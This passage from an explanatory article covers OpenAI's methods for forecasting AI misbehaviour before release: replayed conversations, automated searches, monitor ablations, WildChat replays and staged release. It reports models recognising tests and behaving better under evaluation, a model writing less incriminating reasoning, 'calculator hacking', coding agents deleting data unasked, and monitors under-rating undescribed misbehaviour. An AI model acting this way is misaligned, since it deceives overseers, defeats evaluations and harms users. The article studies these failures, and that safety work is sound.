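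To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. They found that the simulation caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that their software generated replies differently from ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT's software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

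### From research to releases

Later releases could show whether the fix worked, but OpenAI missed the first chance to check. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, included forecasts that the company called experimental. By July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had changed its software too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. The company promised to prioritize such checks in future.

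A forecast for OpenAI's own programmers was more accurate. The company replayed their past coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. When staff used the model, monitoring showed increases similar in size to those predicted.

Someone still has to decide what to do about a forecast. For ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted that the rate of forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, or roughly 2,000 more such replies in every 10 million. The company judged that the rate was still low and released the model. Because the figure is published, outsiders who disagree with that judgment can point to a specific rate.

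### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has named

The forecasts cover only misbehaviour that someone has defined, so searching for new kinds may matter more. The main evidence that this search works is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed it before release. But they ran the search after the release, when OpenAI already knew about the problem. They describe the result as limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour.

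The researchers also searched real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 conversations sampled.

A monitoring program may underrate a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't been described to it. In tests for the GPT-5.5 System Card, OpenAI took a program that monitors coding agents and removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time, to see whether the program would still notice that kind. The program gave at least a moderate rating to 95% of the serious cases, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. Staff at the time mainly reviewed cases rated as serious, so a new problem could be flagged without anyone looking at it. OpenAI uses a different program on ChatGPT conversations,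 and that one may do better or worse.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it will with real users. Replaying past conversations should reduce this problem because real people wrote them.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and decide whether each was a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test set. The tests often had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations sometimes looked like tests too, when users were trying out the model or doing homework.

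A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for mentions of being evaluated. They found such mentions in 27% of tests designed to see whether the model would scheme against its users or developers, and in fewer than 0.02% of real or simulated conversations.

Realistic tests are harder to build for coding agents, because an agent may use hundreds of tools in one task and a developer can't run an unreleased one on live systems to find out what damage it does. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code,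 examples of past responses and read-only access to outside services.

The results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI staff, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference may overstate how much safer Astra is, because its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

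OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown that it suspected a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did well only because it suspected a test, but doesn't rule that out. The check depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information.

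Some of a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be hard to remove. One reply to a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, both of which also happen in real work.

### Simulations by outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat its simulations. They could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

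In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent models. The replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. This is encouraging because the models in the original conversations had never done it.

In Williams and colleagues' comparison, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a particular way, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could learn roughly which problems are common, but couldn't reliably rank two similar models.

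The public conversations are also simpler than much current use. About two thirds of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest, so an auditor would learn little from WildChat about whether a coding agent was safe.

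Outsiders also need the developer to tell them how accurate their results are. Sheahan and Carroll could measure their errors only because they worked at OpenAI and could see the real rates. Nobody has shown that WildChat works as well for other companies' models, and it may work best for OpenAI's because its conversations were originally with OpenAI's models.

### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose a model gives a reply that could kill someone once in every million messages. The chance that a simulation of 100,000 messages contains at least one such reply is

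1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The simulation would therefore miss the problem about nine times out of ten, yet a billion real messages would contain about 1,000 of these replies. If the simulation included one such reply, the developer would estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high. The developer would need to simulate about three million messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

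Developers can make better use of a sample by concentrating on the conversations where the harm is most likely. Suppose 1% of conversations mention a dose of medicine and all the deadly replies occur there. Within that 1%, the rate is 1 in 10,000, so 100,000 of those conversations would contain about ten deadly replies. Multiplying the rate found there by 1% gives the overall rate of 1 in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions, but it works only if someone correctly guesses which conversations contain the harm. The estimate would leave out any deadly replies in conversations about gardening, for example.

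A different approach is to estimate the chance of dangerous replies that have not yet occurred. A model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that has always produced safe answers may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each prompt in a small sample, then uses the distribution of the highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

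In their experiments, the forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had started with. At that ratio, a test of 1,000 prompts could produce a forecast for a million. But the extrapolation assumes that the unseen prompts follow the same pattern as the sample. If attackers discover a trick unlike anything in the sample, the worst case could be far worse than the forecast.

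### What old conversations leave out

A larger sample of past conversations can't show uses that didn't exist when people wrote them. If only the next model can make payments, the old conversations contain no requests to pay a bill, so the simulation can't show how the new model would handle one. Williams and colleagues compared only versions of GPT-5, and they say their results do not show that the method will still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

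The same problem applies to people who have had no reason to use the model yet. A criminal who finds the current model useless for writing malicious software may try again when a better one appears. Some criminals who already use the model may also be missing from the records. The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, software that other companies built on OpenAI's models, "temporary" chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but someone planning a fraud might well choose a temporary chat.

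Harm that builds over months is also hard to see, because the simulation replaces only one reply. Suppose a lonely woman talks to a chatbot every evening. In March it tells her that it understands her better than her sister does. By June she has stopped calling her sister, and by September she talks to nobody else. Each reply might pass as friendly, and her September messages depend on what the chatbot told her in the spring. Having the new model answer one of those messages can't show how six months of talking to it would have affected her.

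In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several exchanges instead of one and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, though several exchanges are still far fewer than a user might have in six months. Their forecast for replies that encourage emotional reliance was also too low by a factor of three. They don't give a specific cause, so the error may be unrelated to slow harm, but it is a poor result for a category where slow harm is a particular worry.

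Finally, the simulation only counts bad replies. The count could include a thousand rude answers that hurt nobody and one wrong dose that kills someone. The developer still has to estimate how many people would act on a reply and what would happen to them.

### Releasing a model gradually

A developer can learn about some of these missing harms by first releasing a model to a few people and watching what happens. OpenAI describes its approach as starting conservatively and improving as it learns from real use. It collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early partners, and gave its own staff restricted access to Astra before allowing wider internal use as a coding agent. Earlier, it had discovered its long-running model's unwanted actions only during monitored internal use.

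The main objection is that the developer learns from harm to early users. Suppose that after a full release, users send a model 10 million messages a day, and it seriously harms someone once in every million messages, or ten people a day. If one victim in ten reports what happened, the model harms ten people on average before the developer gets its first report. If the developer then takes five days to confirm the problem and withdraw the model, another 50 people are harmed, for a total of 60.

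If the developer instead starts with 1% of the traffic, an average of ten people are still harmed before the first report. But the model would probably harm at most one more person in the next five days, so the gradual release spares about 50 people.

The first report would also take much longer to arrive. At 1% of the traffic, the model harms one person every ten days, so the wait would average 100 days. A developer that expands the release after two weeks has only about a 13% chance of having received a report by then. A short trial that finds no serious harm is therefore weak evidence against a rare one. Even GPT-2's nine-month staged release could not reveal what secretive groups were doing.

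The objection is weaker if the early users know the risks and agree to them. A company can start with its own employees or with partners who can check the model's work. But testing with these people is less likely to reveal the harms that matter most. A software engineer testing a flattering chatbot at work will probably laugh at its compliments, while someone in the middle of a breakdown may believe them. Starting with the most vulnerable people would be more informative but much harder to justify. Early users' consent also doesn't cover bystanders, such as a user's mother when the user asks the model to pay her bills.

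Delay has drawbacks too. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group, it argued that a government process restricting access should not become the norm, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computers against attack. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider access, but people are still worse off if they have to wait for a model that gives better medical advice than the one it replaces.

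On balance, gradual release makes sense when the developer can notice harm quickly, withdraw the model and repair most of the damage. A chatbot that makes up search results meets these conditions. An agent that helps someone make a biological weapon does not, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. A model that anyone can download doesn't meet them either, because the developer can't withdraw it.

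For slow harms, the trial would have to last about as long as the harm takes to develop, and companies currently release new models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, so a user who became dependent over six months would probably have switched models before anyone could trace the problem to the first one.
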